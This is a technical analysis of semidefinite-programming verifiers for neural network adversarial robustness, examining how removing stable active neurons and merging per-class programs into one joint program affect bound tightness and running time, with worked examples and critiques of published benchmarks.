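*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how bounds that are quick to compute lose information. An input x in [0, 1] feeds two hidden neurons with pre-activations x + 2 and 2 − x, and the next layer adds their outputs. Interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. But both neurons are active, so their outputs equal their pre-activations and the sum is exactly 4. If the next neuron also had a bias of −4.5, its range under interval arithmetic would be [−1.5, 0.5], and it would count as unstable.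 Substituting the exact sum gives −0.5, which proves that the neuron is inactive.

The choice of bounding method matters more in deeper layers. In the third layer of an adversarially trained MNIST network, Xiao and colleagues counted an average of 31.7 unstable neurons with bounds from linear programs, 43.4 with interval arithmetic and the substitution, and 70.0 with interval arithmetic alone. All three methods gave the same count in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact.

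The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undecided. On one MNIST network, this cut the average time for computing neuron ranges from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image. A semidefinite verifier can safely stop tightening a neuron's range once it knows the neuron is inactive, since it deletes inactive neurons anyway. If it keeps the active ones, tighter ranges for them could still improve its final bound.

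### Substituting active neurons

We can substitute a stable active neuron's pre-activation formula for the neuron wherever it appears. If the formula contains other stable active neurons, we replace those the same way until only unstable neurons and inputs are left.

In a linear program this loses nothing, because the result is still linear. A semidefinite program also contains products, and substitution changes which products it needs. An example with three layers of variables shows the difficulty:

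- inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]
- first hidden layer: p₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2) and p₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 2)
- second hidden layer: z₁ = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − 4) and z₂ = ReLU(p₁ − p₂)

Both neurons in the first hidden layer are stable active, with range [1, 3]. The network therefore computes z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), as in the earlier two-neuron example with ε = 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. The layerwise program gives 2.41 if it keeps p₁ and p₂ and includes the triangle's upper edge.

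The ReLU equality for z₁ is

P[z₁²] = P[p₁z₁] + P[p₂z₁] − 4P[z₁].

All of these entries are in the matrix for the two hidden layers. Replacing p₁ with x₁ + 2 and p₂ with x₂ + 2 turns the equality into

P[z₁²] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁].

The new products connect the inputs with the second hidden layer. Without p₁ and p₂, one matrix covers (1, x₁, x₂) and the other covers (1, z₁, z₂), so neither contains x₁z₁ or x₂z₁.

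### Four inequalities in place of one equality

Boyer and colleagues keep the small matrices and bound each missing product with McCormick inequalities. Since x₁ is in [−1, 1] and z₁ is in [0, 2], the product x₁z₁ satisfies

- x₁z₁ ≤ z₁ and x₁z₁ ≤ 2x₁ − z₁ + 2
- x₁z₁ ≥ −z₁ and x₁z₁ ≥ 2x₁ + z₁ − 2

The same limits hold for x₂z₁ with x₂ in place of x₁. In the preprint, the formulas for the lower and upper limits are swapped, apparently by mistake. As printed, they would require 1 ≤ 0 at x₁ = 0 and z₁ = 1.

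Adding the corresponding limits for the two products gives four inequalities, which replace the ReLU equality:

- P[z₁²] ≤ 2z₁
- P[z₁²] ≤ 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2z₁ + 4
- P[z₁²] ≥ −2z₁
- P[z₁²] ≥ 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2z₁ − 4

Here x₁, x₂ and z₁ stand for their entries in the first columns of the matrices. The inequalities for z₂ are the same with −x₂ in place of x₂.

These constraints are much weaker than the equality and allow x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, with P[z₁²] = P[z₂²] = 2.25, since both upper limits are 3 at that point. The bound on z₁ + z₂ therefore rises from 2.41 to 3, the triangle relaxation's value. In this example, removing the active neurons loses the SDP's whole advantage over the triangle relaxation, because the separate matrices no longer link the two neurons through their shared inputs.

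Part of the loss comes from using only four inequalities. Each product has two upper limits, and we may choose either. In the example, taking the first limit for x₁z₁ and the second for x₂z₁ gives P[z₁²] ≤ 2x₂ + 2. The counterpart for z₂ is P[z₂²] ≤ 2 − 2x₂. Adding these two constraints to the program lowers the bound from 3 to 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

The number of combinations doubles with every missing product. For a neuron in a later layer, these products can involve every input and the unstable neurons of all layers before the previous one. On MNIST, the 784 inputs alone allow 2⁷⁸⁴ upper inequalities for one neuron, so Boyer and colleagues use a fixed rule to generate only four.

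A program could get the effect of all the combinations without listing them by adding one variable for each missing product, limited by that product's own four inequalities. For 784 inputs and a layer with 20 unstable neurons, this would add 15,680 variables and 62,720 inequalities. It takes less computation to solve the program with the four inequalities, pick the tighter limit for each product at the solution, add that combination and solve again. Even with every combination, the example's bound is 2.83 rather than 2.41, because McCormick inequalities use only the ranges of the two factors.

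The error in one product is at most a quarter of the widths of its two factors' ranges multiplied together. At a radius of 0.026, a pixel's range has width 0.052, so the error for a neuron with range [0, U] is at most 0.013U. The program multiplies each error by the product's coefficient, and the errors of hundreds of pixels can add up.

### Why the last hidden layer is exempt

Boyer and colleagues keep the active neurons of the last hidden layer because the joint program's objective multiplies them by the class variables βⱼ. Substituting these neurons would create products of βⱼ with neurons in earlier layers. The last matrix contains such products only for the unstable neurons of the layer just before the last hidden layer, so the program would have to estimate the others, and the solver would minimise an approximation of the margin.

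This reason does not apply to a targeted program. Its objective is linear in the activations, and no later ReLU uses the last hidden layer, so removing active neurons there would not require any products that the program lacks.

### Two ways to avoid the loss

Zhong and colleagues remove active neurons without connecting distant layers by replacing a layer's active neurons with a smaller set, one for each neuron in the next layer. In their example, three active neurons together contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to one output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the other, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Two new neurons can compute these sums. The first sum can fall to −1, so the method raises its bias from 1 to 2 to keep the new neuron active, then subtracts the extra 1 at the output.

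The new network gives exactly the same outputs as the original for all allowed inputs and still connects only consecutive layers. Zhong and colleagues report that the reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs than the originals. On average, α,β-CROWN ran 1.5 times as fast on the reduced networks, and PRIMA ran about twice as fast and certified 60.6% more images.

The saving depends on the next layer being small. Suppose every hidden layer has 30 active and 20 unstable neurons, and the network has ten outputs. In the last hidden layer, ten new neurons, one for each output, can replace the 30 active ones, which leaves 30 neurons in total. The preceding layer now has 30 successors, so replacing its 30 active neurons would take 30 new ones and save nothing.

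The other way is to give up the layerwise decomposition. A single matrix P contains the products between all layers, so substitution requires no estimates. Once most neurons are removed, that matrix is not much larger than the biggest layerwise one. With 784 inputs and nine hidden layers of 20 unstable neurons, it has 965 rows, against 805 for the matrix that covers the inputs and the first hidden layer. Boyer and colleagues tested only layerwise programs in their ablation.

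### How much smaller the matrices become

The table shows the size of a layerwise matrix for two hidden layers of 100 neurons, each with 50 inactive, 30 active and 20 unstable neurons. The last column gives the number of equations that make neighbouring matrices agree in a network with nine hidden layers.

| Neurons kept | Rows | Distinct entries | Overlap equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 201 | 20,301 | 41,200 |
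| Active and unstable | 101 | 5,151 | 10,600 |
| Unstable only | 41 | 861 | 1,840 |

If computing time grows with the cube of the matrix's size, removing the inactive neurons makes computations for such a matrix about 8 times faster, and removing the active ones gives another factor of 15. But two of the matrices shrink less. The last matrix of the joint program keeps the active neurons of the last hidden layer and has a row for each wrong class. With ten classes, it has 210 rows at first, 110 without the inactive neurons, and 80 after the final step.

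The first matrix includes the 784 MNIST inputs, so it shrinks only from 885 rows to 835 and then to 805. It accounts for nearly all the matrix computation in this network, so removing the active neurons reduces the total matrix computation by only about 12%. Most of the time saved must therefore come from having fewer constraints. The number of overlap equations falls by a factor of 5.8, and the number of possible RLT cuts between two hidden layers falls from 7,500 to 1,200.

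### What the ablation measured

Boyer and colleagues tested the removal of active neurons on the MNIST network 9x100, the smallest of their three networks. They compared each program with and without its active neurons and removed the inactive ones in both cases. The programs were the layerwise one of Batten and colleagues, the version with RLT cuts by Lan and colleagues, and the joint program. The time saved depends on the number of stable active neurons for each unstable one:

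| Program | Active neurons per unstable neuron | Reduction in solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Layerwise with RLT cuts | Any ratio tested | More than 50% |
| Layerwise | Above 2 | More than 40% |
| Joint | Above 1.5 | More than 60% |

The removal also lowered the optimal value, but by less as this ratio rose. One likely reason is that only unstable neurons have a ReLU equality to relax, so fewer constraints get weaker when fewer neurons are unstable. Images with fewer unstable neurons probably also have narrower ranges, which make the McCormick inequalities more accurate.

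The joint program lost the most certificates of the three. Boyer and colleagues attribute this to the relaxed ReLU constraints and suggest that tighter bounds would reduce the loss. But the evidence for the joint program is limited, because it was so slow with its active neurons that they tested it on only ten randomly chosen images. One image therefore changes its certification rate by ten percentage points, and each point on its curve of time and bound against the ratio can be based on very few images.

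Boyer and colleagues also propose using the joint program inside branch-and-bound, though they have not built such a verifier. Every split makes a neuron stable within its branch, so the programs would shrink as the search goes deeper. They note that the substitution also works for other activation functions with a linear part, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

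### Stability in mixed-integer verification

Mixed-integer programming verifiers used stability before semidefinite verifiers did. They model an unstable ReLU with a binary variable that indicates whether the neuron is active, and the solver may have to try both values. A stable neuron doesn't need one. The table gives the average share of neurons in each state and the average verification time, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, for five MNIST networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

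| Network and training | Neurons | Unstable | Active | Inactive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear relaxation | 48,064 | 0.6% | 62.8% | 36.6% | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, linear relaxation | 4,804 | 2.5% | 32.3% | 65.2% | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 11.4% | 70.4% | 18.2% | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 13.8% | 21.8% | 64.4% | 3.7 s |
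| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 59.5% | 14.8% | 25.7% | 312 s |

The time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long.

The table also shows why removing only inactive neurons may not be enough. Boyer and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that more than half of the neurons can be inactive, which is true of two of the five networks. In the adversarially trained convolutional network, active neurons outnumber inactive ones by almost four to one.

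Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, go further and remove stable neurons from the network itself. Their algorithm deletes inactive neurons and merges an active neuron into others if its weights are a linear combination of theirs. If every neuron in a layer is active, the algorithm removes the layer and connects the layers on either side directly. Boyer and colleagues cite both this work and *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) on exploiting active neurons in verification.

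The compressed network has to give the same outputs for every possible image, not only for those near one input. Few neurons are stable over such a large region. In MNIST networks trained without regularisation, Serra and colleagues could not remove any neurons. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, they removed an average of 37 neurons from the first hidden layer and 25 from the second, out of 100 in each, but accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.1%. A weaker penalty raised accuracy to 98.1% and still allowed them to remove 19 from the first layer and 11 from the second.

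Finding these neurons used to require solving a separate optimisation problem for each one. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) identify all of them by solving a single problem. On CIFAR-10, this was 183 times faster in the median case than the best earlier method. The result can be used for every image, whereas a robustness verifier has to find the stable neurons again for each input and radius.

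All these removals preserve the network's outputs on the allowed inputs, unlike ordinary pruning, which deletes weights and changes the network. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) experimented with ordinary pruning to make certification easier.

### Training for stability

Since unstable neurons cause most of the difficulty, Xiao and colleagues train networks to have fewer of them. They add a penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

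−tanh(1 + L·U).

The product L·U is negative for an unstable neuron and nonnegative for a stable one. The penalty is close to 1 if the neuron is far from stable and close to −1 if it is clearly stable. Training computes L and U with interval arithmetic, so it also penalizes some stable neurons as if they were unstable.

Xiao and colleagues compared networks with and without this penalty, using a mixed-integer verifier with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows their results for the easiest MNIST setting and the harder of two CIFAR-10 settings. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

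| | MNIST, radius 0.1 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons | 278 → 101 | 666 → 54 |
| Average solving time | 6.4 s → 0.5 s | 83 s → 22 s |
| Images proved robust | 91.6% → 94.3% | 7.1% → 20.3% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.9% → 98.7% | 50.7% → 40.5% |

Solving time depends on the sparsity of the weights as well as the stability of the neurons, because sparser weights leave fewer variables in the constraints. Setting very small weights to zero in the MNIST network cut the solving time from 22 to 12 seconds, while the number of unstable neurons stayed almost unchanged at about 500.

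Xiao and colleagues expect stability to tighten relaxations too, but they tested the penalty only with the mixed-integer verifier. Fewer unstable neurons would also shrink the matrices in a layerwise SDP and leave fewer ReLU equalities to relax.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty led to more proofs and made robustness much easier to measure, but it may also have reduced robustness. A PGD attack left 31.3% of the images correctly classified without the penalty and 26.8% with it, and the verifier found counterexamples that lowered the second figure to 22.7%. The true share of robust images is therefore between 7.1% and 31.3% for the original network and between 20.3% and 22.7% for the new one.

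## Is the joint program as tight as separate ones, and is it faster?

If the joint and targeted programs put the same constraints on the network, the joint program is never tighter and can be looser. Its speed depends on the number of classes. In Boyer and colleagues' experiments, it took longer than the fastest targeted method on MNIST, which has ten classes, and far less time on CIFAR-100. The tightness results below follow from the published constraints but are not in the preprint.

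### Joining never raises the bound

The matrix that minimises the targeted program for class j extends to a feasible solution of the joint program if we set βⱼ to 1 and every other β to 0. In the circle picture, the vector **b**ⱼ is the upward unit vector **e**, and the other class vectors are zero. The entries of the larger matrix are still inner products of vectors, so it is positive semidefinite. The conditions on β hold, and the product of βⱼ with any activation equals that activation, so the joint objective equals the targeted margin against j. Since this works for every j, the joint minimum is at most the smallest targeted minimum.

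When βⱼ is 1, the McCormick inequalities reduce to L ≤ s ≤ U for every class score s. If a targeted program lacks these limits, its minimum may violate them, and the joint program could then return a higher bound. A fair comparison requires adding the same limits to the targeted programs, which takes only two linear inequalities per class.

The cut that requires the selected class to have the highest wrong score does not tighten the joint program either. Let j be the class with the smallest targeted bound. If another wrong class i had a higher score than j in the minimising matrix, that matrix would give i a lower margin, so j would not have the smallest bound. The minimising matrix therefore already satisfies the cut.

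Boyer and colleagues note that certification gets harder as classes are added, because the certified bound is a minimum over more per-class quantities. This holds exactly for the quadratic model. After the relaxation, the joint program's bound is at most the smallest per-class bound and may be lower.

### What the classes have to share

To see where the joint program can lose tightness, we can separate the class variables from the rest of the last matrix. Let z be the activations of the last two hidden layers, and write

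- pⱼ for P[βⱼ], the weight on class j
- mⱼ for P[βⱼz]/pⱼ, the average activations in class j's share
- M for the block of P that stands for the pairwise products of activations.

A symmetric matrix with diagonal blocks A and C and off-diagonal block B is positive semidefinite exactly when

C ⪰ 0,  (I − CC†)Bᵀ = 0,  A − BC†Bᵀ ⪰ 0.

The third expression is the generalised Schur complement, which Ma and Sojoudi also use in their proof about RLT. Here block A covers the constant 1 and the activations, and block C covers the βs. C is diagonal with entries pⱼ, so its pseudo-inverse C† replaces each positive pⱼ with 1/pⱼ and keeps the zeros.

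The second condition says that a class with zero weight has only zero products. In the third, the top-left entry is 1 − Σpⱼ = 0. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row, so two conditions remain:

P[z] = Σ pⱼmⱼ and M ⪰ Σ pⱼmⱼmⱼᵀ.

Each class has its own average activations, but all classes share one matrix of products. The ReLU equalities and range constraints apply to M and to the overall average P[z], so one class can violate them if the other classes offset the violation.

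The targeted programs don't have this problem because each has its own product matrix. A joint program could also have a separate copy of the whole lifted matrix for each class, scaled by pⱼ. Its bound would equal the smallest targeted bound, but it would contain K − 1 full-sized matrices and save nothing over solving the targeted programs separately. Sharing the products across classes keeps the joint program small but makes its bound looser.

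### A certificate lost by joining

A network with one input shows the effect. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and the two hidden neurons are z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x). The correct score is always 1.1. Wrong class A has score z₁ + z₂, and wrong class B has score 1 − z₁ − z₂.

The sum t = z₁ + z₂ equals |x| in the real network, so it lies between 0 and 1. The margin against A is 1.1 − t, and the margin against B is 0.1 + t. Both have a minimum of 0.1, so the prediction is safe.

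The targeted SDPs also return 0.1 for both classes. For B, this follows from t ≥ 0. For A, it follows from t ≤ 1. The vector **t** is the sum of **z**₁ − **x**/2 and **z**₂ + **x**/2, which are radii of the two neurons' circles. Each radius has length ‖**x**‖/2, which is at most ½, so the length of **t**, and therefore t, is at most 1.

Now take a basic joint program with a range constraint on the input only, no triangle or RLT constraints, and McCormick inequalities that use interval arithmetic for the score bounds. Each activation lies in [0, 1], so the intervals are [0, 2] for A's score and [−1, 1] for B's. The program's minimum is −0.15, and one minimising matrix, with rows and columns in the order (1, x, z₁, z₂, β_A, β_B), is

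```
| 1      0      0.25   0.25   0.25   0.75 |
| 0      1      0.5   -0.5    0      0    |
| 0.25   0.5    0.5    0      0.25   0    |
| 0.25  -0.5    0      0.5    0.25   0    |
| 0.25   0      0.25   0.25   0.25   0    |
| 0.75   0      0      0      0      0.75 |
```

The weights are ¼ on A and ¾ on B. Dividing the β_A row by ¼ gives A's averages, x = 0 and z₁ = z₂ = 1, so A's score is 2, although no input produces a score above 1. B's average activations are both zero, which gives B its highest possible score, 1. The average wrong score is ¼ · 2 + ¾ · 1 = 1.25, and the margin is 1.1 − 1.25 = −0.15.

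The shared products make this possible. The constraints limit the pooled square P[t²] to 1. In the targeted program for A, this also limits t to 1. In the joint program, A's t is 2, but its square of 4 has a weight of ¼, so it adds only 1 to the pooled square. B adds nothing because its t is zero.

To prove that −0.15 is the minimum, write p for A's weight and t_A and t_B for the two classes' averages of t.

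1. The condition on M requires p·t_A² ≤ P[t²] ≤ 1, so p·t_A is at most √p.
2. B's score is at most 1, so the McCormick inequalities give t_B ≥ 0. B's contribution to the average wrong score is therefore at most 1 − p.
3. The margin is at least 1.1 − √p − (1 − p), which equals (√p − ½)² − 0.15. Its minimum is at p = ¼.

Tightening A's score bound from 2 to 1 restores the lost certificate. The McCormick inequality P[βs] ≤ Uβ then limits A's contribution to p, so the average wrong score is at most p + (1 − p) = 1 and the margin is at least 0.1. The table shows the effects of other changes to the basic program.

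| Constraints in the joint program | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| No limits on the products of β and the scores | −0.52 |
| McCormick inequalities with interval score bounds | −0.15 |
| As in the previous row, plus the triangle's upper edge and both pairwise class cuts | −0.15 |
| McCormick inequalities with interval score bounds, plus one RLT cut per neuron | −0.07 |
| McCormick inequalities with A's score at most 1 | 0.10 |

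The RLT cut requires the product of a neuron's pre-activation and activation to be no larger than the activation. It excludes the matrix above, where the product is 0.5 and the activation is 0.25, but other false solutions remain.

Linear bound propagation finds the better score bound easily. Its upper lines are z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. Boyer and colleagues take their bounds from α-β-CROWN, so their program would certify this small network. On larger networks, bound propagation is not exact, and any slack in the score bounds can loosen the joint program's result.

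### Score bounds matter more with more classes

Without good score bounds, the joint program can lose more tightness as the number of classes grows. Suppose a network has n inputs in [−1, 1], n hidden neurons zⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ), and n wrong classes, where class j has score zⱼ. No wrong score can exceed 1, and the targeted SDPs give this bound. But if the joint program has no McCormick inequalities, its average wrong score can reach √n.

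The program reaches this value by giving every class a weight of 1/n and setting each class's own activation to √n. The square of that activation is n, so its weighted contribution is 1, which the range constraint allows. The false score is 3 for the 9 wrong classes of MNIST, about 9.9 for the 99 of CIFAR-100, and 31.6 for the 999 of ImageNet-1k.

The McCormick inequalities stop this growth because they cap the average wrong score at the largest upper bound Uⱼ. In this network, interval arithmetic gives Uⱼ = 1 for every class, so the joint program becomes exact. In general, though, bounds on individual wrong scores don't account for the correct class's score, which may rise and fall with the wrong scores.

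Bounds on the margins avoid this weakness. Suppose bound propagation has already proved that the margin against each class j is at least Dⱼ. Then the joint program can include

P[βⱼ(s_y − sⱼ)] ≥ DⱼP[βⱼ] for each wrong class j,

where s_y is the correct score. The left-hand sides add up to the joint objective, because the activations split into one part per class. The right-hand sides add up to a weighted average of the Dⱼ. The joint bound is therefore at least the smallest Dⱼ, so the semidefinite program can't do worse than the linear method that supplied its bounds. This takes one inequality per class.

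Another option, which takes more computation, is to multiply the triangle's three inequalities for each neuron by each βⱼ. Every class's average activations then have to lie inside the triangles. In the example, A has z₁ = 1 at x = 0, where the triangle allows at most ½, so these constraints restore the bound of 0.1. With 100 neurons and 99 wrong classes, there would be 29,700 such constraints.

### The zero eigenvalue in every feasible matrix

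The joint program has no strictly feasible point because the class vectors **b**ⱼ always add up to **e**. The same fact gives an explicit null vector. With the last matrix in the order (1, activations, β), the vector

w = (1, 0, …, 0, −1, …, −1)

has a 1 for the constant, zeros for all activations and −1 for every class. For any feasible P,

wᵀPw = 1 − 2ΣP[βⱼ] + ΣP[βⱼ²] = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0,

because the products of different βs are zero. When P is positive semidefinite, wᵀPw = 0 implies Pw = 0, so w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. In the matrix above, for instance, the first row gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.

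Eliminating one class variable removes w. It also leaves the solver with fewer equations, because the equations for that variable follow from those of the remaining classes. For example, its product with βⱼ becomes P[βⱼ] − P[βⱼ²], which is already zero. Programs for deep networks may still have the near-zero eigenvalues that Ueda and colleagues measured in targeted programs.

The published formulation keeps every β, and Boyer and colleagues solved it with MOSEK. Ueda and colleagues chose a different solver, partly because MOSEK had returned solutions that slightly violated equality constraints. They also warn that one of MOSEK's tolerances may allow negative eigenvalues. Such errors are harmless when the margin is large, but when it is close to zero, the safe procedure is to recompute the bound from the multipliers with an eigenvalue correction, as Dathathri and colleagues do in SDP-FO.

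### Certificates and running times

Boyer and colleagues compared four programs on three fully connected networks, all trained on adversarial examples from PGD. They reproduced the architectures and training from earlier papers as closely as they could. They ran the tests on a machine with a 64-core processor and 264 GB of memory.

The two MNIST networks were tested on the first ten training images of each digit, 100 in all, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.026 for 9x100 and 0.015 for 9x200. The third network, FCNNA, classifies CIFAR-100 images and was tested at a radius of 0.001 on the first ten images of each of the 100 classes.

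The table gives the number of certified images out of those the network classified correctly, followed by the average time per image over all classes.

| Program | 9x100 | 9x200 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 25/96, 5,896 s | 71/100, 5,054 s | 121/139, 2,091 s |
| Layerwise with RLT cuts | 41/96, 3,699 s | 56/100, 12,184 s | one image timed, 92,776 s |
| Layerwise | 41/96, 559 s | 56/100, 906 s | one image timed, 72,136 s |
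| 2018 program | 30 images timed, 6,717 s | 30 images timed, 48,817 s | solver failed |

On 9x100, the joint program certified 16 fewer images than either layerwise program. It also took 1.6 times as long as the layerwise version with RLT cuts and over ten times as long as the plain version of Batten and colleagues.

The joint program did better on 9x200, where it certified 15 more images than the layerwise programs. It took 84 minutes per image, less than half the time of the RLT version but 5.6 times the 15 minutes the plain version needed. Boyer and colleagues say it offers the best trade-off between certification and time, but for 9x200 that depends on how much the extra certificates are worth.

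A verifier could also run the plain layerwise program first and then the joint program only on the 44 images that remain. If those images take the joint program's average time, the whole procedure takes about 52 minutes per image and certifies at least 71 images. Maleki and Adibi propose a sequence of verifiers based on the same idea.

On CIFAR-100, the joint program took 35 minutes per image. The plain layerwise program took 20 hours on the one image it was run on, and the RLT version took nearly 26 hours. At that speed, the plain version would have taken about 116 days for the 139 correctly classified images.

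This explains the missing certification counts but also means only the joint program has a count on CIFAR-100. Boyer and colleagues say their method has the best results on two of the three networks, but it won a comparison only on 9x200.

### Which difference explains the certificates?

The programs in the table differ in more than how they treat classes. The RLT baseline used 10% of the available RLT cuts. The joint program used all of them on 9x100 and CIFAR-100, and 60% on 9x200. It also removed stable active neurons, which the baselines kept.

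The 15 extra certificates on 9x200 probably come from the larger share of RLT cuts. Joining the classes can't itself explain them, since it never raises the bound under equal constraints, and removing active neurons is unlikely to help, since it weakens the ReLU constraints. Boyer and colleagues similarly say that solving one program instead of nine leaves time for more cuts. If so, joining helps indirectly, by freeing time to solve a tighter program.

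The shares of cuts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because removing active neurons leaves fewer possible cuts. With 30 stable active and 20 unstable neurons in each of two hidden layers, the number of possible cuts falls from 7,500 to 1,200. Using all 1,200 is only 1.6 times as many cuts as using 10% of the original 7,500, which is 750.

The result on 9x100 is harder to explain, because the joint program had every RLT cut yet certified fewer images than a layerwise program with none. The shared products, the weaker ReLU constraints or both must have loosened the relaxation more than the cuts tightened it. The ablation tested the joint program on only ten images, too few to show how much of the 16-image deficit would remain if the program kept its active neurons.

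The RLT baseline looks weaker than in the tests by Lan and colleagues, where the cuts doubled the certified share on a network the same size as 9x100. In the new comparison, the cuts multiplied the running time by 6.6 on 9x100 and by 13 on 9x200 but did not increase the total number of certificates on either network.

Several differences could explain this. The networks are retrained copies, and the better pre-activation bounds from α-β-CROWN may have left less for the cuts to improve. The 10% share may also have been too small, since the original algorithm increases it to 20% when the first attempt fails. Whatever the reason, beating this baseline on 9x200 is weaker evidence than beating the published version would be.

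Using training images also limits comparisons with the results of Lan and colleagues, who used test images. A network usually has larger margins on images it was trained on, so the new certification rates may be higher than they would be on test images. But all the programs were tested on the same images, so this doesn't favour any of them.

The table also lacks a column for linear bound propagation, which is a more serious omission. α-β-CROWN, the tool that supplies the joint program's pre-activation bounds, can certify images by itself. Its predecessor, β-CROWN, reached 69% on the earlier 9×100 network, compared with 26% for the joint program here, but the networks and images differ. Without α-β-CROWN's own results, we can't tell how many of the joint program's certificates needed a semidefinite program.

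### How much does the CIFAR-100 result prove?

The CIFAR-100 network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly. Random guessing would get 1% right, but the network is still far from a useful classifier. The joint program certified 87% of the correctly classified images, but only 12% of all the images.

The radius is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so no other image stored in that format lies within the radius. A certificate covers tiny numerical changes, such as those from image preprocessing, but not the visible or nearly visible changes that adversarial attacks usually make.

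A small radius helps the joint program in particular. It makes more neurons stable, and the joint program removes the stably active ones, which the baselines keep. It also narrows the score ranges, so the joint program can exclude more classes. The use of all RLT cuts also suggests that few neurons were unstable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so if the cuts cover the inputs, each unstable neuron in the first hidden layer adds 9,216 cuts.

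The targeted methods could use the same information to remove active neurons and to skip classes that score bounds already rule out, which at this radius might be many of the 99. The 35-fold advantage over the plain layerwise program therefore reflects other savings as well as the effect of joining, and it is based on only one image for the slower method.

### How the time grows with the number of classes

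Boyer and colleagues also varied the number of classes. They merged three collections of small greyscale images into one dataset with 67 classes: EMNIST Balanced (letters and digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They trained networks on subsets with 5, 20, 50 and 67 classes and verified one image per class at a radius of 0.01.

The RLT program's time rose steeply with the number of classes, while the joint program's time stayed about the same, as intended. The targeted method has to solve up to 66 programs with 67 classes, compared with 4 with five classes.

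The test leaves out the plain layerwise program, which was the fastest method on both MNIST networks. The four networks were also trained separately, so they may differ in how many neurons are stable. The smallest setting has just five images. The comparison covers only time, and without certification counts we can't tell whether the joint bound gets looser as classes are added.

For a given network, the layerwise program's running time grows linearly with the number of classes, because each extra class adds one program of about the same size. Boyer and colleagues mistakenly describe this growth as exponential. The plain layerwise program took 129 times as long on CIFAR-100 as on 9x100, but the increase from 9 to 99 wrong classes accounts for a factor of only 11. The remaining factor of nearly 12 comes from the different network used for CIFAR-100, which has almost four times as many inputs.

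We can use the published times to estimate when one joint solve is faster than separate solves. For the table, we divide each targeted time by the number of wrong classes to get the time per solve, then calculate how many such solves would take as long as the joint one.

| | 9x100 | 9x200 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise, time per solve | 62 s | 101 s | 729 s |
| Layerwise with RLT, time per solve | 411 s | 1,354 s | 937 s |
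| Joint solve, in layerwise solves | 95 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Joint solve, in layerwise RLT solves | 14 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

These estimates assume that the targeted methods solved a program for every wrong class. If they stopped at the first negative bound or skipped some classes, each solve took longer than the table shows, and the joint program needs fewer classes to be faster than separate ones. On 9x100, the joint program would need about 95 wrong classes to match the plain layerwise program, even if its time did not increase as classes were added. On CIFAR-100, it would be faster with three or more wrong classes.

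The joint program's running time must eventually increase with the number of classes, because its last matrix gets larger and it has more pairwise constraints. Up to 67 classes, this growth may be small compared with the work on the rest of the network. The largest experiment has 100 classes, and there are no results for ImageNet.

For larger problems, Boyer and colleagues suggest semidefinite solvers that run on graphics processors, or a conic bundle method, which approximates the semidefinite condition using a few eigenvectors at a time. They tested neither. An abstract for ROADEF 2026, a French conference on operational research, repeats the claim of significant speedups but adds no figures. The code is public, so other researchers can run the missing comparison of the joint program with targeted programs that have the same neurons removed, the same share of RLT cuts and the same class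 exclusions, and with α-β-CROWN on its own.
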